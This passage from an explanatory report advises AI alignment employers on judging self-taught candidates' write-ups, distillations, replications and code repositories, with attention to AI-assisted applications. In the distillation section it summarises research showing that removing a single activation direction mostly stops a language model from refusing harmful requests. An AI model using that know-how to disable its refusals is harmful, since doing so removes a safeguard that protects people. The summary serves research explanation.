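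How carefully the employer reads also matters. The average job on Freelancer.com attracted about 51 applications, so employers had reason to skim. An alignment employer may also have only a few minutes for each applicant at a first screen, and will mostly notice the title, summary, graphs and quality of the prose, which are the parts AI can produce most easily.

arXiv has already seen this happen with research papers. Singh (2025) interviewed its founder, Paul Ginsparg, whose son had asked a chatbot on a hiking trail how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes the chatbot had produced a complete paper, with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. The paper had no technical content.

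Ginsparg explained that moderators could once reject a bad paper after a quick look because its author plainly didn't know the field. Now the abstract and individual paragraphs read well, and the problems appear only when someone follows the argument and finds that steps are missing or that the conclusion doesn't address the claims in the introduction. Ginsparg thought good prose might even have become a sign of a bad paper.

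Most of the growth in submissions came from new authors, not from established ones lowering their standards. Ginsparg's evidence is arXiv's rejection rates and long experience with its submissions. arXiv also gets papers from people who would never apply for a research job, so alignment applicants are probably better on average. Even so, many polished preprints by unknown authors are now weak, and most self-taught candidates are unknown authors.

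The Freelancer.com studies may also understate the problem, because the AI tool introduced there in 2023 could only write text. Gault (2026) reports that researchers now use AI to analyse data, write code and design parts of experiments, so a candidate can get help with the research as well as the write-up.

Some employers won't mind if a project was done mainly by AI agents. UK AISI wants people who can direct agents, and such a project is fair evidence of that. But an employer can use the same agents itself, so it needs to know what the candidate added. The finished paper can look much the same whether the candidate chose an unusually good question, noticed that the agent's first result was wrong, or only typed a one-sentence prompt.

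One result from Freelancer.com is mildly encouraging. Most workers sent the tool's draft with little or no editing, but one standard deviation more editing time went with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted applications. Cui and colleagues compared applications by the same worker, so the result isn't just due to better workers editing more. Workers may still have edited more when they particularly suited the job, but employers seem to have noticed something that the workers added.

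### What the forums changed

LessWrong started with a fairly permissive rule. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let established users write with AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything and avoided the typical chatbot style. A rough guide was to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. A note on the same page bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

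In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* replaced most of this. Text that a language model wrote or substantially revised must now go in a labelled block, even if a person edited it afterwards. Software scores each post for AI writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold, including posts by established users, whom the site used to treat much more leniently. New users can use the labelled blocks, but a first post made up mostly of them is unlikely to be accepted.

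LessWrong's concern about AI-written text is close to an interviewer's. When people write something themselves, readers can ask why they are so confident of a claim and expect a real answer. If a model wrote the claim, the author may reread it and find that they don't believe it. One commenter made Spence's point in programming terms, calling writing a post yourself a "proof-of-work" that AI greatly weakens.

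Nanda objected to the new rule. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has a language model rewrite it as a post in Nanda's style, and then edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have required the label on several of Nanda's popular posts, including the guide that advises newcomers to publish.

A moderator replied that Nanda's posts were fine, and the site's detector had given them all a score of zero. But moderators didn't want to rely on authors' judgement, because even some highly rated users had wrongly believed that their AI-edited text still expressed their views. Nanda had used a lot of AI help despite the zero scores, so a low score reveals little about whether a writer used AI.

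LessWrong's rule covers only the writing, which is its biggest gap for an employer. Authors can use AI to find facts, arguments and examples as long as they write the text themselves, and code is exempt. A post that passes was probably written by its author, but an AI agent may still have thought of the experiment, run it and interpreted the results.

The EA Forum chose to label AI-written posts rather than reject them. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing, which worked badly. Some people who had barely used AI added unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI writing and claimed at the top that they had edited it substantially. Since July 2026 the forum has run every post through Pangram, a commercial detector, and either labelled it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written or left it unlabelled. Moderators set the thresholds so that posts with a small amount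 of AI text often get no label. Authors can see the label before they publish and can dispute it.

A label marking a post as AI-written may lose an honest candidate some readers, since some people say they skip such posts. The moderators found the AI-text detector Pangram remarkably accurate when they used it internally. Cui and colleagues call current detectors error-prone, but the study they cite is from 2023, and the tools have changed since.

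### What arXiv changed, and who finds it harder to post

arXiv's rules matter more to a candidate's CV, because a preprint there looks more like formal research than a forum post does. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, observes in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that simply having a paper on arXiv can confer status in AI research. That status gives people a reason to submit weak papers. If a preprint impressed nobody, fewer people would bother to fake one.

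In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. A self-taught candidate who writes a good distillation, such as a survey of interpretability research, can post it on a forum or blog straight away, but can't put it on arXiv until it has passed peer review.

Since January 21, 2026, every new arXiv author has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the field. Before then, a university email address was enough. The change affected students and other newcomers at universities most, because people without a university address already had to find an endorser. Those without one now also have to compete with the university newcomers for endorsers' attention.

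arXiv asks endorsers to check that a paper suits the subject area and to turn down anyone who lacks a basic grasp of the field, but endorsers don't review the paper. arXiv recommends that authors ask someone they know personally, such as a thesis adviser. Someone who works alone can find related papers and email one of their authors, though arXiv discourages sending requests to lots of people at once. A candidate who has done a fellowship can ask their mentor, which is much easier.

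A university email address still helps in some subjects. According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, mathematicians may get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional email address and a paper on the site that a co-author submitted. A self-taught theorist with such a paper would meet only the second condition.

An arXiv endorsement could help employers, since it means one established researcher was willing to let the paper onto arXiv. But arXiv keeps the endorser's identity private, so an employer can't judge whether that person has high standards. Candidates who want credit for the endorsement would have to name the endorser, and preferably get a reference from them.

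An independent researcher hindered by this rule published the *Open Letter (2026)*, which argues that the system disadvantages people outside institutions and proposes a provisional route in which arXiv would review such papers itself. The researcher reports disclosing a disability and asking for an accommodation, to which arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how many others have had the same trouble.

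In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with clear evidence that they never checked an AI's output. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave examples such as references to papers that don't exist and a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from their experiments.

Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would need peer-reviewed acceptance before they could post again. The site's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which the requirement applies in some cases, depending on the offence, and typically ends after three accepted papers.

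That is still a heavy penalty for someone building a portfolio. A year is long enough to miss several rounds of fellowship applications, and many applicants have fewer than three peer-reviewed papers. arXiv also normally holds all co-authors responsible, so one careless co-author can get everyone banned. Checking that every reference exists takes an hour or two.

Employers can't rely on arXiv to catch most careless papers. Richardson told Times Higher Education that a study had found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers on four preprint servers in 2025. Richardson doubted that arXiv's staff could judge so many cases and handle the appeals.

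In October 2026 arXiv also limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 40,363 papers in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators can spare, and notes that rejected papers count towards it. Hardly any self-taught candidate will reach the limit, since a serious project usually takes months.

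Peer review is also becoming harder for newcomers to get. ACL Rolling Review organises reviewing for the main conferences on language processing. In May 2026 it received about 17,000 papers, and 38% of them came from authors with no publication record it could find, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). Since October each paper has had to come with someone qualified to review or chair. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. A first-time author can avoid the lottery by working with an experienced co-author, but one who works alone has to enter it. The organisers plan to mentor people who aren't yet qualified to review.

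All these rules make public work slightly better evidence, because fewer people can post without effort. But much of the extra effort goes into finding someone established to help, which is far easier for a student in a good laboratory than for an equally able person working alone. In Spence's terms, the venues have made the signal hard to send again, but it now partly separates people with contacts from people without them.

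### What is still hard to fake

An employer can question a project's author instead of relying on the finished work. They can ask why the author used a particular model and not a larger one, what the author tried first, and which result would have changed the author's mind. An author who made these decisions can usually answer at once and describe dead ends that aren't in the write-up, but one who left the decisions to an AI has to work out afterwards why the AI made them.

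Candidates can prepare for questions about their project, with an AI's help, but they don't know which decision the interviewer will ask about. To be ready for any question, they would have to understand the project about as well as someone who had done it, and at that point the employer may not care very much who did what. So answering well still depends on understanding the project, even when producing a good paper doesn't.

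Only 18 of the 132 applicants with good projects are strong. If 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others did well in a conversation about their project, the employer would be left with about 14 strong applicants and 23 others, roughly the same odds as before AI. The half-hour calls would take 66 hours, whereas reading the original 31 projects for half an hour each would have taken under 16.

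Talking to applicants can also mislead an employer. In a video call, a candidate can have a chatbot open in another window. Confident talkers may seem to understand more than they do. Honest people forget things, as yeedrag did in the Google DeepMind interview, and someone who ran every experiment two years ago but didn't reread the project before the call could sound much like someone who ran none of them. Nobody has measured how well discussing a candidate's own project predicts performance in alignment jobs.

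Candidates would find it harder to get help from a chatbot at an in-person trial like METR's, where the employer can give them a new problem and watch what they do when the first experiment fails. Few employers could run such a trial for 132 people, though.

Some older public work is also hard to fake, since nobody could have used a modern AI agent to write a careful forum post in 2021. But an early date helps only people who were already writing about alignment five years ago, and employers who rely on it will overlook good people who started last year.

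## What separates a strong research write-up from a weak one?

Several experienced researchers have published advice on research write-ups, and they mostly agree that a good one makes a modest claim that the author has tried hard to disprove.

### The criteria Nanda gives applicants

Nanda explains in unusual detail how he judges newcomers' research. MATS's *AI Interpretability* lists the qualities he wants in the fellows he mentors and how applicants can show them.

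| Quality | How it shows in an application |
|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | Open reasoning about what the applicant believes and why |
| Practicality | Lots of experiments, not just reading and theorising |
| Scepticism | The limits of the evidence, and other ways to explain it |
| Agency and creativity | A good experiment that Nanda hadn't thought of |
| Intuition about models | The applicant's starting hypotheses and the reason for each experiment |
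| Clarity | Findings that the applicant presents and explains clearly |

Applicants can be decent on all of Nanda's criteria or outstanding on one. He also hopes to see enthusiasm but gives it little weight because it is easy to fake. He much prefers a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating but wildly overconfident one.

The list is undated and comes from an older round, probably in late 2024 or 2025. Nanda's criteria for the later round that closed in August 2025 were similar: clear writing, good taste in problems, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on a summary. They could submit earlier research instead, but he held it to a higher standard, so an applicant with a good public project may do better to start a new one.

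Nanda's stream has relied on a task like this for years. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* quotes a comment in which he described his admissions as heavily based on a work task, with no interviews. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists a deadline of December 23, 2025 for the summer 2026 round. About 32 applicants would get a place in a five-week online phase, and about eight of those would continue to the 12-week programme.

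The general MATS application has changed more. For the winter 2027 cohort, which closed to applicants in September 2026, MATS gives applicants for empirical research one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. Mentors may then set their own questions, interviews and work tests.

Nanda's preferred topics have changed along with his team's. The MATS page *Neel Nanda* describes an approach that starts from a safety problem and uses whatever method suits it. The method can be as simple as reading a model's written reasoning and changing parts of it, so an elaborate technique alone won't impress him.

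These are one mentor's criteria for one kind of research, but people in neighbouring fields give similar advice. Nicholas Carlini, who studies machine learning security, makes many of the same points about careful experiments in *How to win a best paper award* (2026). Both draw on their own experience, and neither has measured whether people who write this way turn out to be better researchers.

### A claim the evidence can support

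Nanda's 2025 guide, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims. Carlini allows only one idea per paper, and wants every experiment and paragraph to connect to it. Both think readers will remember very little of a paper, so writers should choose what they want readers to remember.

The wording of a claim determines how much evidence it needs. "We found a model that does this" needs one trustworthy example. "Models generally do this" needs many models and settings, and "our method is the best way to do this" needs a comparison with other good methods. A self-taught candidate with a small computing budget can often support only the first kind of claim, which is fine. A weak write-up tests one small model and then makes a claim about language models in general.

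A careful author also separates their own contribution from earlier work. Nanda studied a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Another researcher had already used a fairly complicated technique to find a representation of the board inside the model. Nanda showed that a simpler technique could find it too, and took care to claim only that. An employer who knows the earlier work will notice if a candidate takes credit for it.

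A result may also be just noise. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Many fields accept anything below 0.05. Nanda thinks this is too lenient, and cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology findings. Findings with p-values of 0.005 or less held up 74% of the time, but those between 0.005 and 0.05 held up only 28%.

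For exploratory work, Nanda suggests doubting any result whose p-value isn't below 0.001. Someone who explores a model for a week might test 20 ideas. If all 20 are wrong and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 0.001 it is about 2%. In a good write-up, the author therefore says how many ideas they tested and which predictions they made before seeing the data.

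Three striking model outputs prove little if the author picked them from 500. Nanda recommends also showing randomly selected examples, unless the claim is only that a behavior can occur.

### Baselines and rival explanations

Readers can't interpret a result without comparing it to a baseline, which is a simpler method or explanation. Nanda often sees people show that a technique gets decent results without checking whether an ordinary alternative would do better. Some include a baseline but put little effort into it. If an author tunes their own method for three weeks and the baseline for an afternoon, the comparison mostly reflects the difference in effort.

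When a new method changes several things at once, the author should also remove them one at a time so that readers can tell which changes helped. This is called an ablation, and leaving it out is a common reason a complicated method looks cleverer than it is.

Testing rival explanations is harder, because the author has to think of them first. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) lists this among the marks of a useful paper, along with separating intuition from conclusions that the evidence supports. The best experiments are those where the rival explanations predict different results, since a result that fits all of them doesn't help the reader choose between them.

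Carlini recommends anticipating a sceptical reader's question and running the experiment that answers it. Carlini has more than once spent several hours on extra work just to change "sometimes" to "usually" in a paper. Nanda reads much as Carlini expects. When he sees a bold claim, he assumes it is probably false and looks for a hole. He generally stops reading if he finds one that wasn't checked, but he can get very excited about the paper if it was checked and the claim survived.

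Even a successful prediction can mislead. In one project, before he had the main evidence, Nanda worked out which algorithm a small network ought to learn. The evidence seemed to confirm it and he felt very confident, but later work found that the network was doing something else, based on the same branch of mathematics. If this can happen to someone who leads an interpretability team, the write-up of a candidate's first project should probably include a sentence or two on what else might explain the result.

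### Limitations, reasons and the summary

Authors know more about the weaknesses of their work than any reader does, which is why Nanda wants them to write those weaknesses down. He thinks much better of work when its authors admit its limits early, though he isn't sure whether this makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

A strong write-up states specific limitations. "Larger models may behave differently" is true of almost every project a beginner could do, and takes no effort to write. "All our false statements were about geography, so the method may only work there" is more useful because the reader learns which conclusion to doubt and what to test next.

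Authors can easily leave out the reasons for their choices, such as why they used a particular model or stopped at 100 examples, because those reasons seem obvious to them after a few months. Nanda is happy for applicants to try lots of experiments without a plan for each one and interpret the results afterwards, provided they are open about it. He also regrets that formal papers usually leave out practical knowledge, such as what went wrong and what the author misunderstood for months, and suggests putting it in an appendix or a blog post.

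An appendix describing two failed attempts may be the most informative part of a write-up for an employer, because it shows some of the author's judgement and gives an interviewer something to ask about.

The summary is important despite being short. Nanda advises spending about the same amount of time on each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined, and says he is only half joking. Someone who has reviewed applications for MATS and CHAI internships similarly advises assuming that readers will spend only a few minutes at first, and making everything easy to skim.

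A reader who stops after the summary should know what the author found, how they found it, and how much to trust it. Carlini notes that the abstracts of his favourite papers all contain at least one specific number. Each figure should also make sense on its own, with a caption that gives its main point. Carlini considers a figure too complicated if its main point can't be stated in one sentence.

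### One probe, written up twice

A candidate might want to know whether a language model's internal activity indicates if a statement is true. When a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The candidate writes 1,000 short statements, half of them false, and records the activations for each. They use 900 of the statements to train a probe, a simple classifier that sorts true statements from false ones using only the activations. The probe classifies 91 of the remaining 100 correctly.

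The weak version of the write-up begins like this:

> We present a deception detector that reads a language model's internal activations and catches falsehoods with 91% accuracy. This is an important step towards AI systems that cannot lie to us.

The number is correct, but almost all the context for it is wrong or missing. A false statement isn't in itself a deception, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you think is false. This model hasn't tried to make anyone believe anything, since it was only given sentences that the candidate wrote. The summary also omits the size of the test and doesn't compare the probe with a simpler method.

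In the strong version, the candidate first works out how precise the 91% is. The standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 100), or about 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 91% ± 5.6 points (1.96 standard errors), or about 85% to 97%. (The Wilson method, which works better for percentages close to 100, gives 84% to 95%.) With only 100 test items, the probe could easily be several points better or worse than 91%.

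The candidate then trains a baseline that uses only how often each word appears in a statement, with no input from the language model. It gets 88 of the same 100 statements right. The candidate looks through the data and finds that this works because they had used words like "always" and "never" much more often when making up false statements.

Because both classifiers were tested on the same statements, the candidate can check whether the probe's 91 is really better than the baseline's 88 by looking at the statements that only one of them got right. Suppose the probe alone was right on eight and the baseline alone on five. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 58% of the time, so the candidate can't tell from these results whether the probe is better. If the classifiers kept disagreeing at this rate, the candidate would need about 1,100 test statements for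 an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point difference.

The new summary is less exciting:

> We trained a probe to separate true from false statements using a language model's activations. It classified 91 of 100 test statements correctly (95% interval: 85% to 97%). A baseline that only counts words got 88 right, and our test is too small to show which is more accurate. The probe may be detecting our choice of words rather than whether a statement is true. We did not test it on statements the model wrote itself, or on deception.

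These extra checks might take a day, and they let an employer see that the candidate thought of the obvious objection, tested it, and reported the result despite probably hoping for a different one.

Carlini advises against hedging in an abstract, and a nervous beginner can hedge too much. Writing "Our results may potentially suggest" would make either version worse. The strong version claims less, so it needs little hedging. It states both scores without qualification and uses "may" once, for the question the experiment left open.

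### Why a good negative result beats a shaky positive one

The candidate could test the rival explanation by writing 100 new statements in groups of four, such as "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Italy", "Rome is in Italy" and "Rome is in France". Each word appears equally often in true and false statements, so counting words should score around 50%.

If the original probe gets 54 right, the interval is roughly 44% to 64%, so the probe may be doing no better than guessing. In that case, the 91% probably came largely from word choice, and the project now has a negative result.

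To analyse the result well, the candidate has to find out what failed. They could train a new probe on balanced statements. If that one works, the model's activations do contain information about truth, and the first probe had learned the wrong thing. If it fails too, there might be a bug. The candidate can check by training a probe for something easy, such as whether a sentence mentions Paris. If even that fails, the problem is in the code.

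Nanda told newcomers in 2025 that he considers a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result much better than a poorly supported positive one. He often sees people read too much into weak evidence because they think only positive results are worth sharing. In his view, research is new if it should change how likely a reader thinks something is. Convincing evidence that a promising method fails does that, while a shaky success changes little because a sensible reader already expected some by chance.

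Employers also have reason to like an honest negative result because they will have to rely on the candidate's reports later, including when an experiment the team was counting on has failed. A candidate who has publicly reported their own disappointing result has given some evidence of how they would behave then.

Nanda himself raises the fair objection that anyone can fail. A project can fail because the idea was bad, because the researcher was incompetent, or through bad luck, and readers often can't tell which. A post that only reports "we tried this and it didn't work" therefore gives readers very little evidence of its author's ability. Checks like the Paris probe make a failed result more informative because they rule out the most embarrassing explanations.

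Conference reviewers often prefer positive results, so a candidate who needs a formal publication may be at a disadvantage if they honestly report a negative one. Negative results are easier to publish in a forum post. Carlini finishes about one in five of the papers he starts, and suggests that an abandoned project might still make a workshop paper or a blog post. For a self-taught candidate, writing two pages about a failed project takes little extra effort and gets something out of a month's work.

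### What a distillation can prove

A distillation claims no new result, so a reader has to judge it differently. The usual argument for writing distillations, from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), is that when researchers publish ideas without explaining them properly, everyone who comes later has to do the missing work. Olah and Carter call this backlog research debt. It includes poor explanations, half-digested ideas and bad notation, as the EA Forum post *Distillation and research debt* summarises.

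Poor explanations waste more effort as a field grows, because an author explains an idea once but every reader has to work to understand it. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save nearly 28 hours. In a group of researchers who need to understand each other's work, each person writes one explanation but has to read everyone else's. As the group grows, they eventually can't keep up and specialize more narrowly.

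Olah and Carter think distilling an idea well often changes it rather than just polishing it, by finding a better way to picture it or write it down. This can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they conclude that the field can't hand the job to less skilled people.

In *Call For Distillers* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for more people to explain other researchers' work. Wentworth thought that many alignment researchers were mediocre or worse at explaining their work, and that even good writers lost time to it. One of Wentworth's own posts came out about two months after the rough mathematics was ready because the explanation took so long. Distillers could invent examples and work out the intuition behind the mathematics, either alone or with a particular researcher. Wentworth suggested that newcomers who wanted to work with a researcher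 first prove themselves by distilling some of that researcher's public work.

Many people took up the idea, and contests and training programmes encouraged others to do the same. At least one reader later wrote that some of the results were great but many were mediocre, and admitted to flinching at the word "distillation" in a title. A candidate with an excellent distillation might therefore do well to leave the word out of the title. Beginners had written explanations as part of learning, and most weren't good at it yet, which supports Olah and Carter's warning.

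A good distillation shows that its author understood something difficult and can explain it to others, and employers want both abilities. But the original researchers had already chosen the question, designed the experiments and dealt with whatever went wrong, so the distillation gives little evidence that its author could do the same. For example, someone who explains interpretability papers well may not know what to try next when a probe fails.

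Some researchers think this distinction between distillation and original research is too sharp. One replied to Wentworth that original research also starts with confusion that gradually clears, and that someone writing an explanation may discover that the original is wrong, which would be a new result. A distillation that corrects a real error deserves credit as research, but most distillations don't correct one.

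### Telling explanation from paraphrase

A paraphrase usually keeps the original's order, examples and technical terms and changes the other words, so its author might have understood everything or almost nothing. An explanation contains things the author could only have worked out by understanding the idea.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", which Nanda co-wrote, found that a single direction inside a language model controls whether it refuses a request. A write-up might accurately paraphrase this as "The paper shows that refusal is mediated by one direction in activation space", but someone could write that after reading only the title.

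An explanation would start by describing the model's activations as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for harmless requests from the average list for harmful ones gives a direction, in roughly the sense that "three steps north and one east" is a direction. Removing the component along that direction while the model is running mostly stops it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model start refusing harmless ones. The author might then point out that the model could still have many different reasons for refusing, all feeding into the same direction.

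The best sign that a writer understands a paper's idea is a sentence explaining where the idea stops applying. Other good signs are a new example, especially one with numbers the reader can check, and a prediction for a case the paper didn't cover. A reader in a hurry can look for the first example and see whether it comes from the paper.

People can now use language models to explain papers well, so a clear distillation is weaker evidence of understanding than it was when Wentworth wrote. An interviewer can still test understanding by asking the author for an example that isn't in the post.

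Writing a distillation can also put a candidate in touch with the researcher whose work they are explaining. Someone who distilled one of Wentworth's posts reported that understanding the mathematics took two or three hours and the whole job took about three days. Wentworth read several drafts and discussed them with the writer, which probably took about two hours. Few self-taught candidates otherwise get that much of an established researcher's attention, and the researcher may remember them when an employer asks.

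### Replications that rerun and replications that extend

Replications are a common first project because someone else has already chosen the question. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, by a research lead at the research group Timaeus, recommends that beginners first follow a guide to replicating a machine-learning paper, then replicate one in their own area without a guide, looking at existing code only when stuck. Next, they should try a small open problem that looks as if it would take a weekend, though it will take longer. They should then write up the results and publish the code, so that they have something to show employers.

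If a replication stops when the numbers match, it seems right for the candidate to treat it mainly as practice and to show people their work on an open problem. Downloading and running the original code shows little more than an ability to install software. Rebuilding the method from the paper's description is much harder, because papers leave out details and the first attempt rarely works. A rebuilt method is decent evidence of programming ability and patience, but little evidence of whether the candidate can choose what to test.

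An extension starts to show that. Suppose the probe with 91% accuracy came from a published paper and two candidates replicate it. Both get 90%. The first stops there, while the second tests whether the probe is just detecting word choice by adding the word-counting baseline and writing the balanced statements. That might take only a few more days, but the second candidate has now found a weakness in a published result and shown most of the qualities on Nanda's list.

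A good extension tests something whose result a reasonable person couldn't confidently predict. Running the same probe on a slightly larger model from the same family adds little, since it would probably give about the same answer. Nanda is uninterested in projects where a standard method works in a standard setting, because he would have predicted that result.

Nanda values large, careful replications of shaky results, and good failed replications of popular papers, though he thinks many reviewers disagree. A failed replication carries some risk for an unknown author, because readers will suspect a mistake in the newcomer's work before they suspect one in the paper. Before publishing one, the candidate should run the original code if it is available, confirm that it gives the published numbers, and find where their own version starts to differ. They should also write to the paper's authors,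 who may have forgotten to mention a setting. If the results still disagree after these checks, the candidate has done original research.

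## What does a code repository show about its author?

Readers can use an author's code to check whether the experiment gave the result reported in the write-up. Nobody seems to have studied how alignment employers read repositories, so the evidence on how employers use them comes from ordinary software hiring.

How much a reader learns from a repository depends on how long they spend looking at it. The candidate's first probe for true statements got 91 of 100 right, compared with 88 for counting words, but only 54 on balanced statements. Suppose the candidate then wrote 1,000 balanced statements in groups of four and trained a new probe on 900 of them, and the new probe got 83 of the other 100 right. The candidate put everything on GitHub and linked to it from their CV.

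### Two minutes: the README

The README is the page of text that GitHub displays below a repository's list of files. A reviewer can read it in two minutes and learn what the candidate asked, what they found and how to run the code. A good README for this project would start with the question and the four scores, followed by one figure and the command that produces it.

The README in a weak repository often explains how to install the software but gives no result, or is left over from a template. A reviewer can also compare the README with the CV. If the CV claims a "deception detector" but the README reports 54 out of 100 on balanced statements, which is close to chance, the reviewer has reason to think the CV overstates the work, even without reading any code.

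GitHub also shows whether someone copied the repository from another one and when the author made each commit (a saved set of changes). Sixty commits over five weeks suggest the project developed gradually. A single commit is harder to interpret, because many honest people work privately and tidy up before publishing.

### Twenty minutes: the code that could change the result

In twenty minutes, the reviewer can open a few files. Separate folders for the data, experiments, tests and saved results help, but layout matters less than the few lines where a mistake would change the conclusion. In this project, those lines choose the 100 test statements.

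If the code picks the test statements at random, the score of 83 is not trustworthy, because a probe that has memorised the answers to three of the four Paris and Rome statements may get the fourth right without having learned anything general about truth. A random split puts the other three statements in a test statement's group into the training data about 73% of the time (0.9³). The candidate should instead keep each group together, with 225 groups for training and 25 for testing. Doing this is decent evidence that the candidate understood the data.

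Tests are short programs that check whether the code works as intended. Twenty tests of trivial functions are worth less than one that stops the run if a group appears in both the training and test data. Another good test trains a probe on shuffled true and false labels. The probe should get about half the statements right, and with 100 statements it should get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time. If it gets 75 right, the answers are probably leaking into its input.

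The reviewer can also check whether the author specified the exact versions of the libraries and language model that the code uses. Libraries change, so code that worked in March may crash or give different numbers in November. The model can change too, since its developer can replace the files without changing the name.

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as which groups go into the test. Fixing the seed lets other people repeat the run, but the author may have tried ten seeds and kept the best result. If a probe's true accuracy is 88%, its highest score from ten tests of 100 statements will be about 93%. Results from several seeds are therefore better evidence than a result from one fixed seed.

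In a repository for an evaluation, which tests how a model behaves, the code that scores the answers deserves the most attention. For example, if it counts any answer containing "I can't" as a refusal, it will wrongly count "I can't wait to help". The author should save the model's answers so that a reviewer can read some. If the scoring is wrong for 10% of answers, someone who reads 20 at random has an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

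### Two hours: a clean run

In a clean run, the reviewer copies the repository to a fresh machine, installs the listed libraries, runs the command in the README and compares the result with the published one. Typical problems are a file path that exists only on the author's laptop, a dataset the author forgot to upload, or a notebook whose cells only work in an order the author didn't write down. These problems don't make the research wrong, but a new colleague would soon run into them.

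If rerunning the code gives a score of 82 instead of the published 83, that's usually fine, because different hardware can round numbers slightly differently. If the score drops to 61, the published figure probably came from a different version of the code. A reviewer with time left can try a new seed or add ten statements of their own. They can also put the random split back and see whether the tests fail.

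Even a perfect clean run doesn't justify the author's conclusion. The code behind the overclaimed "deception detector" could give 91% every time.

A clean run of the repository takes two hours per applicant, so an employer is likely to do one only for finalists, if at all. A coding agent can now do most of this work. Candidates can also use one to test their code before applying, so a repository that doesn't run is now harder to excuse.

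### What employers looked at on GitHub

In ordinary software hiring, employers seem to have looked at code repositories only briefly. For *Activity traces and signals in software developer recruitment and hiring*, Marlow and Dabbish (2013) interviewed managers and developers who used GitHub when hiring or looking for work. According to a summary in *A lot of talk and a badge* (Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile, 2024), the interviewees considered a GitHub account more reliable and easier to verify than a list of skills on a CV. But employers used only the traces of activity that they could verify quickly.

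*Visual Resume* (Kuttal, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the employers generally didn't read the lines of code a developer had changed, and took the project's reputation as a sign of the developer's quality. Most also ignored how the developer had dealt with other people, even though they considered this important for hiring. They mostly looked only at the total amount of activity, which is a poor guide to ability.

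The effort required explains much of this. Kuttal and colleagues point out that to judge one person's work on a shared project, an employer had to find the project from the developer's profile, scroll through everyone's commits to find that developer's, and open them one at a time. Reading the discussion of a change took even longer.

Researchers built a tool that collects a developer's contributions in one place and tried an early version on nine people from industry. All nine started with the tool's summaries and then opened the contributions themselves. People may be more thorough than usual when they know researchers are watching, but the result suggests that employers will read more when it's easy. An applicant can get some of the same benefit without the tool by linking to the one file or discussion that best shows their work, with a sentence on why it's worth reading.

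GitHub's achievement badges are quick to check but mostly uninformative. Calefato and colleagues followed about 6,000 developers for the first six months after GitHub introduced the badges in 2022. Of the badges they analysed, only the one for having a popular project was a reliable sign of the quality it was supposed to indicate, which was popularity. Developers can earn a badge called YOLO by accepting a change without a review, and some worried about what recruiters would think of it. Somebody working alone could get this badge without being careless, because they have no reviewer.

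The interviews are 13 years old and concern ordinary software jobs. A mentor choosing alignment fellows knows the subject and has more reason to read the experiment. Still, a busy reviewer doing a first screen may well not look beyond the README.

### How much developers think it helped

In a 2017 survey, GitHub asked people who use and build open-source software how important their involvement in open source had been in getting their current job. Geiger (2017) reports the 2,033 answers in *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey*.

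| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 618 | 30.4% |
| Somewhat important | 448 | 22.0% |
| Not too important | 352 | 17.3% |
| Not at all important | 361 | 17.8% |
| Had made no contributions | 254 | 12.5% |

About 60% of the respondents to GitHub's survey who had contributed to open source thought their contributions had been at least somewhat important in getting their current job. But GitHub found most of its respondents through open-source repositories, so the survey largely missed developers who got good jobs without using them. GitHub also asked about people's current jobs, so someone who published code for two years and never got an offer had nothing to report.

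More than half of the respondents who answered a related question contributed to open source as part of their paid work. Earlier contributions were obviously relevant for people hired to maintain an open-source project, but few alignment jobs are like that. Respondents were also guessing why someone else had hired them.

### More commits before a new job

Developers also behave as though employers look at their code. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, studied 22,896 GitHub users who moved to a different city between 2015 and 2021. Of these, 7,211 also changed the employer or university on their profile at about the same time. They treated this group as job movers and compared it with the other movers, because moving house disrupts coding whatever the reason for the move.

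They used the difference-in-differences method. They measured how much each group's activity changed between an earlier period and the 15 months before the move, then subtracted the other movers' change from the job movers' change. They measured activity by counting commits to public projects on which only that user had worked, since an employer can credit those entirely to one person.

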